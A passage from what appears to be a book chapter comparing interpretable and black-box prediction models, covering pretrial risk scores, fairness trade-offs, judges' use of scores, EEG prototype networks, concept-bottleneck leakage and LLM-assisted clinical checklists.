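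Those figures make the models look better than they are, because predicting "no violence" for everyone would also have been right 89% of the time. People did badly mainly because they overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers had told them how rare it was.

A ranking test is more informative. Lin and colleagues gave people and models 15 facts about each offender from a southwestern state, including employment and drug use. They then measured what share of the offenders who returned to prison had been ranked in the riskier half. The share was 58% for people, barely better than chance. It was 74% for the LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire, and 80% for a logistic regression. Participants did not have to be judges, so the experiment is better evidence that simple models beat untrained intuition than that they beat judicial experience.

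### Twelve prediction problems in two states

Wang and colleagues made the broadest comparison between readable models and black boxes for this purpose. They predicted six kinds of new offence over six months and two years, using data on 1,954 people from Broward County and 250,778 from Kentucky. Rudin was on the team. Arnold Ventures partly funded the work, although the results did not favour its own tool. The table shows AUCs for the two-year predictions that courts care about most.

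| Model | Florida, any offence | Florida, violence | Kentucky, any offence | Kentucky, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.751 | 0.777 |
| RiskSLIM score | 0.624 | 0.655 | 0.708 | 0.744 |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.649 | 0.711 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not reported | not available | not available |

Wang and colleagues conclude that black boxes were not significantly better than interpretable models on any of the twelve problems. That conclusion is fair for Florida, where the results varied a good deal between parts of the data. But in Kentucky, XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on all twelve, by 0.004 to 0.015. The twelve outcomes overlap, but this small lead is probably real because the data cover a quarter of a million people.

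The readable models that came so close were also mostly additive models, which nobody would work out by hand. The short RiskSLIM score trailed XGBoost by 0.051 on the main Kentucky problem. It gives people one point if they have at least two previous arrests that led to a conviction, another at three and another at five. It ranked people about as well using only that count as the PSA did with seven items.

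In Kentucky, each round of cross-validation produced nearly the same score, and for violence and drug offences all five rounds produced identical scores. The Broward rule lists were much less stable, probably in part because the data covered far fewer people.

#### Moving a model to another state

An additive model trained in Kentucky predicted any new offence in Florida with an AUC of 0.612, compared with 0.663 for a model trained in Florida. The Florida model had an AUC of 0.704 in Kentucky, compared with 0.750 for the Kentucky model. Short scores lost about as much AUC when used in the other state.

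One reason is that age is related to reoffending differently in the two places. The chance of a new offence was highest between about 18 and 29 in Broward County, but in the early to mid-30s in Kentucky. Almost all of the Florida scores used age, while none of the Kentucky scores did. Wang and colleagues also counted new charges in Florida but only charges that led to convictions in Kentucky, so some of the loss may come from the change of definition.

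They recommend that each place train its own model and update it regularly. A small county may not have enough cases for this. The PSA, whose developers used about 1.5 million cases from some 300 jurisdictions, ranked Kentucky defendants slightly better than the additive model from Florida did. Broad data can therefore partly make up for a lack of local data.

#### Calibration of the PSA

Kentucky's judges saw the PSA's raw total, from 0 to 13, and a label of low, medium or high risk. Up to 9 points, a higher total meant a higher rate of new convictions, and black and white defendants with the same total had similar rates. These patterns did not hold from 10 points upwards, perhaps because very few people scored 12 or 13. The scaled score, which merges all totals from 9 to 13, showed both patterns throughout but ranked people by risk slightly less accurately. A court that shows judges the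 raw total should therefore avoid treating a 13 as clearly higher risk than an 11.

### What the ties mean

A three-item score does as well as 137 questions here, apparently because the data contain very little useful information and the score captures nearly all of it.

In the sample that Dressel and Farid used, 48% of people were arrested again, so predicting no arrest for everyone would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time and the best simple model in Lin's study 68%, so about a third of the predictions were still wrong. Other tools perform similarly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, compared with about 0.86 for the intensive-care scores in the previous section.

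The ties in accuracy are a good reason not to buy a secret tool, but they give little reason to rely on the simple one. Ties are also likely if chance plays a large part in who is arrested, because noise removes much of the advantage of complex models.

Better data may help more than better algorithms. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the regression ranked people more accurately when it had ten extra facts about each person. Verrey and colleagues seek better data in the Police National Computer, which holds criminal records from across the United Kingdom. They report that their models predict general and violent reoffending better than existing tools. The models would make a new prediction after every conviction, and the police could use it to decide whom to supervise.

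Their review of eleven earlier machine-learning studies found AUCs from 0.69 to 0.82. Logistic regression or a close relative did best in five of the seven studies that tried it, random forests in three of seven, and neural networks in one of six. A regression with many variables may still be hard to read, but these results give courts little reason to start with a black box.

### Arrests and convictions as outcomes

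All these models predict what the police and courts will record. Arrest records omit crimes that nobody detected and include people who did nothing wrong. Counting only convictions removes many mistaken arrests but also omits guilty people whose cases prosecutors dropped.

Suppose 30% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence within two years. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second, so the arrest rates are 15% and 7.5%. A perfectly calibrated score for arrest would give people in the first neighbourhood twice the risk, although they offend no more often. Testing the score against arrest records could not reveal the problem, because the records contain the same distortion.

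Heavier policing also affects the inputs to a score. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves in a simplified model that it makes "high risk" labels less reliable for the people it affects. For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 50 of whom will commit a violent offence. A score based on past arrests flags 30 of those 50 in both groups. Among the other 950, it flags 10% in the lightly policed group and 20% in the heavily policed one, because more of them have arrest records. Of the people flagged, 30 of 125 (24%) in the lightly policed group will commit a violent offence, compared with 30 of 220 (14%) in the heavily policed one.

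Detention causes another gap in the records. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can see whether they would have offended while free. A model trained on people whom judges released may be wrong about those they detained, and testing it only on released people will not reveal any such errors.

### Why most flags for violence are wrong

Even with perfect records, rare outcomes are hard to predict for individuals. Pollanen starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the share of future offenders that a tool flags divided by the share of everyone else that it flags. If π is the share of all defendants who will offend, then

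share of flags that are correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/likelihood ratio)).

In most American jurisdictions, according to Pollanen, 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial, and current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. With a rate of 3% and a ratio of 4, only 11% of flags are correct, so a court that detained everyone flagged would detain about nine people for each one who would otherwise have been arrested for a violent felony. At the same 3% rate, the ratio would have to be at least 32 for half the flags to be correct.

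Recalibrating the score cannot fix this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can make the score convey risk more accurately. A judge who reads "11%" will probably react differently from one who reads "high risk". When a score is published, it is easy to print such a percentage beside every total. The same limit still applies to readable models, black boxes and judges.

### The fairness conflict

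In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County with their later records. Räz reports that the tool was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, at 63% and 59%. But it more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

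Northpointe, the company that then owned COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. In its view, a score is fair if a "high risk" label is right equally often for each group, and COMPAS passed that test. Rudin's group also disputed that COMPAS depended on race. Wang and colleagues report that the group found a similar difference in error rates with a model that used only age.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. Here is a made-up score with two levels, applied to 1,000 people in each of two groups:

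| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, arrested again | 360 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| People with a low score | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, arrested again | 80 (20%) | 140 (20%) |
| High scores among people not arrested again | 240 of 560 (43%) | 120 of 680 (18%) |
| Low scores among people arrested again | 80 of 440 (18%) | 140 of 320 (44%) |

In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score were arrested again, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet among people who were not arrested again, those in Group A were more than twice as likely as those in Group B to have a high score. This happened because 44% of Group A and 32% of Group B were arrested again, so more of Group A got a high score, including more people who were not arrested again.

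A court could equalise the false alarm rates at 18% by moving 353 of Group A's high scorers, chosen at random, to the low category. But 39% of Group A's low scorers would then be arrested again, compared with 20% of Group B's, so a low score would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. Demirchyan (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness*, explains that when groups have different rearrest rates, as they do in Broward County, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's. Demirchyan argues that lawmakers have to choose a standard openly, because otherwise developers and critics can each pick the one that suits them.

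A readable score helps people see where the conflict comes from. Anyone with the PSA's table and a set of records can calculate how many points each group gets for pending charges or earlier convictions, and what would happen if the court dropped an item. They can then debate whether that item reflects behaviour or policing. But publishing a score doesn't remove the conflict, because the same arithmetic applies to published and secret scores. Even the age-only model had unequal error rates.

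The readable models in Kentucky did fairly well on the tests that Wang and colleagues chose. The RiskSLIM score for any new offence had an AUC of 0.705 for black defendants and 0.708 for white defendants, and it was well calibrated for both. The additive model was also calibrated for that outcome, but not for violence, where observed risk did not rise with predicted risk. Neither AUC nor calibration measures whether error rates are equal across groups, so a model could pass both tests and still fail ProPublica's.

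### What judges did with the scores

A published score can improve decisions only if judges use it. Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of pretrial decisions in 2011. In a 2018 paper, Megan Stevenson reported that releases then rose slightly, but the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. She also found small increases in missed court dates and pretrial crime.

Across the state, white defendants gained more from the change than black defendants did. Wang and colleagues summarise the finding: judges in different counties applied the scores differently, but black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. A fair score can therefore widen a racial gap in release if some counties use it differently from others.

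#### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials called commissioners saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results after a two-year follow-up. The commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. These were their decisions for people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity:

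| Decision | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 45% | 58% |
| Bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher bail | 25% | 23% |

Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in any other outcome, including new criminal activity (28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it), violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness.

They suggest two likely reasons. First, the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. *Advancing Pretrial*, a website that supports the tool's users, lists more favourable local studies. It reports, for example, that higher scores went with significantly more missed court dates and arrests in Fulton County. A significant difference can still be small, so the two findings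 need not conflict.

Second, bail seems to have had little effect. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without payment but not if given bail, and that the rest would act the same way in either case.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the same trial. Decisions agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was not shown and 75% when it was. If showing it changed decisions in about 6% of cases, and the bail decision affected the outcome for 5% of those people, the outcome would change for only about three people in 1,000, an effect the trial was far too small to detect.

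Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the decisions were correct, counting it as a mistake to set bail for someone who would have caused no trouble or to release someone who would have. The PSA did not reduce the rate of mistakes. Always following its recommendation would have led to significantly more mistakes when the trouble measured was missed court dates or violence, mostly because bail would have been set unnecessarily. A court that worries much more about crime than about unnecessary bail might weigh those mistakes differently.

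#### A harsher bench in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a sister trial in four Utah counties and found a much wider gap between judges and the tool. When the tool recommended release without payment, judges who had not seen the recommendation set cash bail about 80% of the time, and judges who had seen it did so about 72% of the time. The score evidently had some influence, but judges still overrode it in most of these cases. In Dane County, the recommendations were usually harsher than the commissioners' decisions, so a single national figure for how often judges depart from the PSA would mean little.

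Interviews suggest one reason for the overrides. Judges interviewed for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) paid more attention to the charge and the details of a defendant's history than to the scores. One said of the recommendations, "I never look at these", though others reviewed and deferred to them. For the judges who went straight to the details, the most useful part of a transparent tool may be the list of facts printed beside the total.

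Imai and colleagues point to a deeper problem that better scores of the usual kind would not solve. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without bail, but not how bail would change that outcome. Two defendants can both have a 30% risk of arrest, but bail might prevent one arrest and make no difference to the other, or even make it more likely by causing the defendant to lose a job. A judge who sets bail for everyone with a high score treats these cases alike.

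The most encouraging field result comes from a black-box model, a random forest whose forecasts Pennsylvania's parole board used. Verrey and colleagues cite a 2017 evaluation by Richard Berk, which found that the forecasts reduced both violent and non-violent reoffending. The evaluation was not a randomised trial of the effect on crime, and parole decisions differ from bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find no other court or parole system using such advanced methods, and they conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

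## When the data are complex

Rule lists and risk scores can lose their transparency when the data are complex. Lists tend to grow when the outcome depends on intricate combinations of variables, and they may become too long for anyone to follow. Signals, images and text have no ready-made columns such as age, so a black box may have to produce the inputs, and then even a short list or score is no longer transparent.

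### How many rules hard data need

*MOSS* (2025) reports how well small sets of rules predict a quantity as the number of rules increases. It measures this with R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | 5 rules | 10 rules | 15 rules | 20 rules | 25 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer workload | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Robot arm, acceleration | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
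| Robot arm, position | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

Fifteen rules are nearly enough for the workload data. For the arm's position, which depends on all its joint angles together, the last five rules raised the share of variation explained by only 0.013. Even if each additional five rules added as much, 75 rules would explain only about half the variation.

Classifiers show a similar spread. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also fitted FERL, their fuzzy-rule method, at a size between the compact and deep versions. This 43-rule version was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the six-rule version, and the 143-rule version was another 4.0 points more accurate. The larger versions also choose their cut-points differently, so size may not explain the whole improvement. Fuzzy-UCS, which keeps a large population of overlapping rules, averaged 1,483 rules but was right in 78.6% of cases,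 less than a point better than the six-rule model.

Billa and colleagues could not predict from features of the data which classifier would do well, so an analyst has to fit models of several sizes and see where accuracy levels off.

### Patterns that defeat short lists

Parity is about as bad for rule lists as a pattern can be. An example is a lamp wired to ten switches, where flipping any switch turns the lamp on if it is off and off if it is on, and the lamp is lit when an odd number of switches are up.

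Suppose a lamp has ten switches, and flipping any one of them turns it on or off. Suppose also that every rule in a list predicts "lit" and the default is "unlit", much as every rule in the Broward list predicts arrest. Each rule must specify all ten switches, because flipping a switch it left out would change the lamp while the rule still applied. Each rule therefore covers only one setting of the switches. The lamp is lit in half of the 1,024 settings, so the list needs 512 rules with ten conditions each. *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) gives the general formula for unordered rules, which is 2^(n−1) rules for n features.

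An ordered list can be shorter if its rules predict both outcomes, because early rules can remove the exceptions to later ones. Suppose the switches are divided into groups of two, two, three and three. The lamp is unlit if the number of switches up is odd in all four groups or even in all four, and 128 early rules cover those settings. In every setting where the lamp is lit, exactly one group differs from the other three. Since the early rules have already removed the settings where all four groups match, a later rule can specify three matching groups and ignore the fourth. Covering every lit setting takes 192 such rules. The full list has 320 rules plus a default of "unlit", which is considerably shorter but also too long for anyone to follow.

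Greedy algorithms also have trouble choosing a first question. If all settings of the switches are equally common, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so no first question looks useful. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) points this out for decision trees. A risk score can't express the pattern at all, because it would have to add points for a raised switch in some settings and subtract them in others.

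Suppose instead that a patient is at high risk if at least five of ten symptoms are present. A risk score can express this in one line, with one point per symptom and a cut-off of five. A list whose rules all predict high risk needs 252 rules, one for each set of five symptoms. A list whose rules all predict low risk needs 210, one for each set of six absent symptoms. An analyst whose rule list keeps growing should therefore try a score before deciding that the data are too complicated for any readable model.

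Better inputs can also shrink a model. Beck and Fürnkranz show that parity needs only 2(n − 1) rules, or 18 for the lamp, if some rules define helper conditions that other rules can use, such as "an odd number of the last three switches are up". In their experiments, rule networks with these intermediate layers predicted better than flat rule sets. The lamp would need eight helpers, though, and Beck and Fürnkranz did not test whether people could read them. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, new concepts slowed readers down.

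A person who understood the wiring could do better still by adding a column for the number of raised switches. The single rule "if the number is odd, predict lit" would then be enough. This works because anyone can check the column by counting switches. When a neural network supplies the column, the rule may be just as short but much harder to check.

### Reading only the part that applies

When a model needs many rules, one option is to keep them all and show each person only the rules that decided their case. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) argues for this approach in models with up to about 1,900 rules, since far fewer rules match any one case.

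Krishnamoorthy counted the conditions in the whole model and the conditions a reader has to consult for one prediction, averaged over twelve data sets.

| Model | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's method | 72 | 30 |
| RuleFit (a weighted sum of rules) | 78 | 78 |
| XGBoost | 1,773 | 279 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 13,597 | 29 |

The boosting machine takes by far the longest to read in full, but its explanations of single predictions are the shortest. They would suit an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her. They are also exact, unlike LIME's, because they list the terms that the model added up to make the prediction.

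They are much less useful to someone who has to approve the model before anyone uses it. If a model with 1,900 rules contained one like the asthma rule, it might go unread until a patient with asthma arrived, and the doctor on duty would then have to recognise the mistake. The count somewhat overstates the boosting machine's complexity, because it treats every small step in a curve as a separate condition. A reviewer could spot a dip in the plotted curve in seconds.

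The largest model in the comparison came from a dataset on epileptic seizures, with 11,500 brief EEG recordings. The boosting machine used 145,155 conditions and reached an AUC of 0.991, while RuleFit used 152 and reached 0.987. But the number of conditions doesn't measure whether the rules are meaningful. The inputs are 178 successive voltage readings from one second of EEG, and a rule such as "reading 93 is above 120" is easy to apply but means nothing to a neurologist, who looks for shapes in the trace.

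### Signals and the people who read them

The seizure score 2HELPS2B uses EEG patterns that neurologists already have names for, rather than raw voltages, so its result is only as reliable as their reading of the EEG.

Experts often read the same EEG differently. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) collected labels from 124 raters at 18 centres, who sorted recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". On average, two raters agreed only 52% of the time. Such disagreements can change a patient's risk score. A patient whose only certain item is an earlier seizure has one point and a predicted risk of 12%. If a second reader sees repeating discharges on one side of the brain, she has two points and a predicted risk of 27%, and the total can't be used to determine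 which reader is right.

Neural networks can now do some of this reading. *ICU-EEG Pattern Detection by a Convolutional Neural Network* (Degano, Quintard and colleagues, 2025) describes one that detects EEG patterns in intensive care. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* presents SpikeNet2, which detects epileptiform discharges, the spikes and sharp waves that add a point to the 2HELPS2B score. If a hospital used such networks to fill in the score, its staff could still check the sum, but they would have to read the EEG themselves to check the items.

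Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, tried to make the reading itself easier to follow. Their network stores real recordings as prototypes, or typical examples, of each pattern. It converts a new recording into 1,275 numbers, measures how close these are to each prototype's numbers, and adds up the similarities using weights for each pattern. A doctor sees the prediction beside the stored recordings that contributed most to it. The network ranked cases significantly better than SPaRCNet, a leading black box, for seizures and all four seizure-like patterns.

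Eight medical workers without specialist EEG training then classified 100 recordings with and without the network's help, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was much higher with help, at 71% compared with 47%. It is unclear how much the prototypes contributed, because the screen showed both a similar recording and the network's predicted probabilities, and no group saw only the probabilities. The researchers had also chosen recordings on which experts mostly agreed, so the test left out many of the doubtful cases that cause trouble in practice. On patients from another hospital, the network's average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

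Later work applied the same idea to epileptiform discharges. The models in *ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023) and *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) compare a new trace with stored examples. Both papers report that their models are as accurate as the best existing ones.

With prototypes, a doctor can look at the two traces and dispute the match if she decides they are not alike. But a deep network still calculates the similarity, and the doctor can't see which features of the traces it compared. It might match two recordings because of an electrical fault that both share. A prototype network is therefore easier to check than an ordinary neural network but harder to check than CHADS2.

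### Concepts that carry more than their names

Researchers have tried a similar approach for images. A concept bottleneck model has two parts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ).

A neural network g estimates a list of named concepts ĉ, such as "red crown" or "hooked beak", from an image x. A simpler model f uses only those estimates to predict the outcome ŷ, such as the species of bird. This model can be a rule list, a tree or a regression.

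Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared several choices for that second part. On photographs of 200 bird species, their rule model was right in 65.2% of cases and logistic regression in 70.7%. When they limited the regression to the same number of concepts as the rules, its accuracy fell to 58.1%. The regression had been more accurate because it combined many concepts, which also makes it harder to read. On an easier set of animal photographs, every version was right about 95% of the time.

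These models can be less transparent than their familiar concept names suggest, because the network usually supplies each concept as a number between 0 and 1, and that number can carry extra information. For example, the network might give 0.9 for a red crown on a woodpecker and 0.7 for a red crown on a finch. Both values mean "yes, the crown is red", but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

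Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which traces the finding to two papers from 2021, defines one form of it, task leakage, as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's estimate and Y is the outcome. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The estimate leaks information if it reveals more about the outcome than the true concept would. It can also leak information about other concepts.

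Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy and can raise it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests for such an increase. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from information other than those concepts. Another test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question*, starts with the concepts least related to the outcome and checks whether the network's estimates of them predict the outcome better than their true values do.

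A good result on such tests still needs checking. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs. One scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the outcome directly from the image, without using its concepts.

Leakage also undermines one of the main attractions of these models, that a person can improve a prediction by correcting a wrong concept. If someone changes 0.7 to 1 because the crown is plainly red, the correction erases the hidden signal that the second part relied on, and accuracy may fall.

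A partial remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information. Rounding removes the decimals, but the network can still output a wrong "yes" whenever that helps to predict the outcome. Rule lists have a small advantage because their cut-points are visible. A rule such as "red crown above 0.85", or two different cut-points for the same yes-or-no concept, should make a reader suspect that the number carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

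### Rules found in a learned representation

A study from September 2026 takes a more roundabout route to readable rules. Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, work with ordinary tables of patient data, but look for rules in a neural network's internal description of each patient. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network that condenses each record into 16 to 128 numbers.
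2. Fit a small decision tree to those numbers and keep its best rules, such as "z5 above 0.44 and z11 at most −0.21".
3. Find the five original variables that most influence the numbers in each rule.
4. Fit a tree with two levels of questions to those variables, to predict which patients the rule covers.

The rule in step 2 means nothing to a doctor until it is translated into "glucose above 127.5 and body mass index above 29.8", which any doctor would recognise as a warning sign for diabetes.

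The translated rules had an average AUC 0.14 higher than rules mined directly from the original variables. These AUCs are for single yes-or-no rules, where AUC equals the average of the rule's accuracy on people with the outcome and its accuracy on people without it, so they are not comparable with AUCs for whole scores.

| Data | Rules from original variables | Rules in the network's numbers | Translated rules |
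|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Pima women | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy (a rare inherited disease) | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Income | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes, national survey | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Readmission to hospital | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

A faithful translation should perform about as well as the original, but on most of these data sets the translation performs far better. On the diabetes survey it scores 0.209 higher, so the two rules must classify at least 21% of people differently, counting those with and without diabetes equally. On the heart data it scores 0.268 lower, so the rules must differ on at least 27%. The study does not report how often the rules agree, but these figures show that the translation often describes a different group of patients.

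So the gain may have little to do with what the network learned. The translation step gives equal weight to the two groups it tries to separate, which helps when one outcome is rare. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues mention no such weighting for the rules used as a comparison. The translation step also limits rules to two conditions. An ordinary tree with the same weighting and depth might well produce "body mass index above 30 and high blood pressure" without any network, but the study did not include that comparison.

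The translated rules are still useful if they predict well, since anyone can test them on new patients without knowing where they came from. Because the rules are readable, people can also spot mistakes. One rule predicts heart disease when a patient's heart rate goes above 149 in an exercise test and a stress marker on the electrocardiogram stays low. Both are usually signs of a healthier heart, so someone should check whether the labels in the data were reversed.

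### Features and rules from language models

Language models can suggest the rules. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a program that builds checklists in which every item is worth one point. A language model proposes rules after it is given a description of the data and summary statistics, but no patient records. Ordinary code discards any rule that predicts poorly or overlaps too much with an earlier one. A second language model rejects rules that make no clinical sense, and a third assembles the checklist.

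This is one of its checklists, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis. FEV1 is the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the normal amount.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| FEV1 has fallen at least 15% from its five-year best | 1 |
| FEV1 is 50% or less | 1 |
| FEV1 is 30% or less | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home | 1 |

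Two points mean high risk. A reader can quickly see that an FEV1 of 30% or less is enough by itself, because it also meets the 50% condition. The first and last items show what the language model adds, because they combine or compare measurements in ways that someone would otherwise have to think of and add to the data by hand.

Over eight prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk, 0.66 for RiskSLIM and 0.72 for logistic regression. When the researchers let a language model write the checklist without testing its rules on data, the average fell to 0.59, so most of AgentScore's value comes from testing the rules the model suggests. Eighteen clinicians compared four of the checklists with scores from FasterRisk and were told to assume that both predicted equally well. Overall, 67% preferred AgentScore's checklists.

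The language model proposes the checklist items, and doctors then use the checklist without it. Anyone can check "FEV1 is 50% or less" against a patient's chart, so it hardly matters that a black box proposed it. It matters much more when a language model fills in the items for each patient, because the model can then misread a patient's notes.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested six clinical calculators on 1,200 synthetic emergency notes. When the system used the common shortcut of treating anything a note does not mention as normal, it put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. In the alternative approach, the language model marked each item as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation from the note as evidence, and ordinary code calculated the range of possible scores.

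In the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate. If a patient has two points and nobody has recorded her troponin, a blood test worth up to two more, her total could be from 2 to 4. The code prompts for the result because it could change her category. If she had no other points, the test couldn't raise her total above 2, and the code would not prompt for it. This method chose the right category in 99.4% of cases and put 0.1% of patients in too low a category. It needed about half as many questions as a system that requested every missing item.

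Those percentages are optimistic, since a language model wrote the notes and a program played the doctor. Of 584 real case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for HEART only 13% did. A system that returned a definite score for every report would have had to guess many of the inputs, and the total would not show which ones.

### Passing hard cases on

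A readable model can decide some cases and leave the rest to a complex model. For example, a rule list could end with "otherwise, use the complex model" instead of its usual default. Anyone whose case the rules decide then gets a full explanation.

The closest evidence comes from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, whose rules can return several possible answers when the evidence is unclear. The 143-rule version gave a single answer in 74% of cases. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, the rules decide 740 and get 666 right. They would get 166 of the other 260 right, while a black box would get 195. Passing those cases on raises the total from 832 correct to 861. (Only the 74% and the overall accuracy of 83.2% come from the study.)

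But 260 people would then get a decision that nobody can explain, and these are the doubtful cases, where a reason is most useful. A court or hospital with enough staff could have a person decide them instead. The six-rule version would be easier to read but would leave more cases to be decided this way, because it gave a single answer only 66% of the time.

The scheme also depends on the simple model detecting cases unlike those it was trained on. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested this by removing one class from the training data and then giving the model cases from that class. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar cases, the 143-rule version rejected 36.5% of the unfamiliar ones. This was the best result in the comparison, ahead of methods designed for the purpose, but the rules would still have classified nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar cases without having been trained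 on any similar ones.
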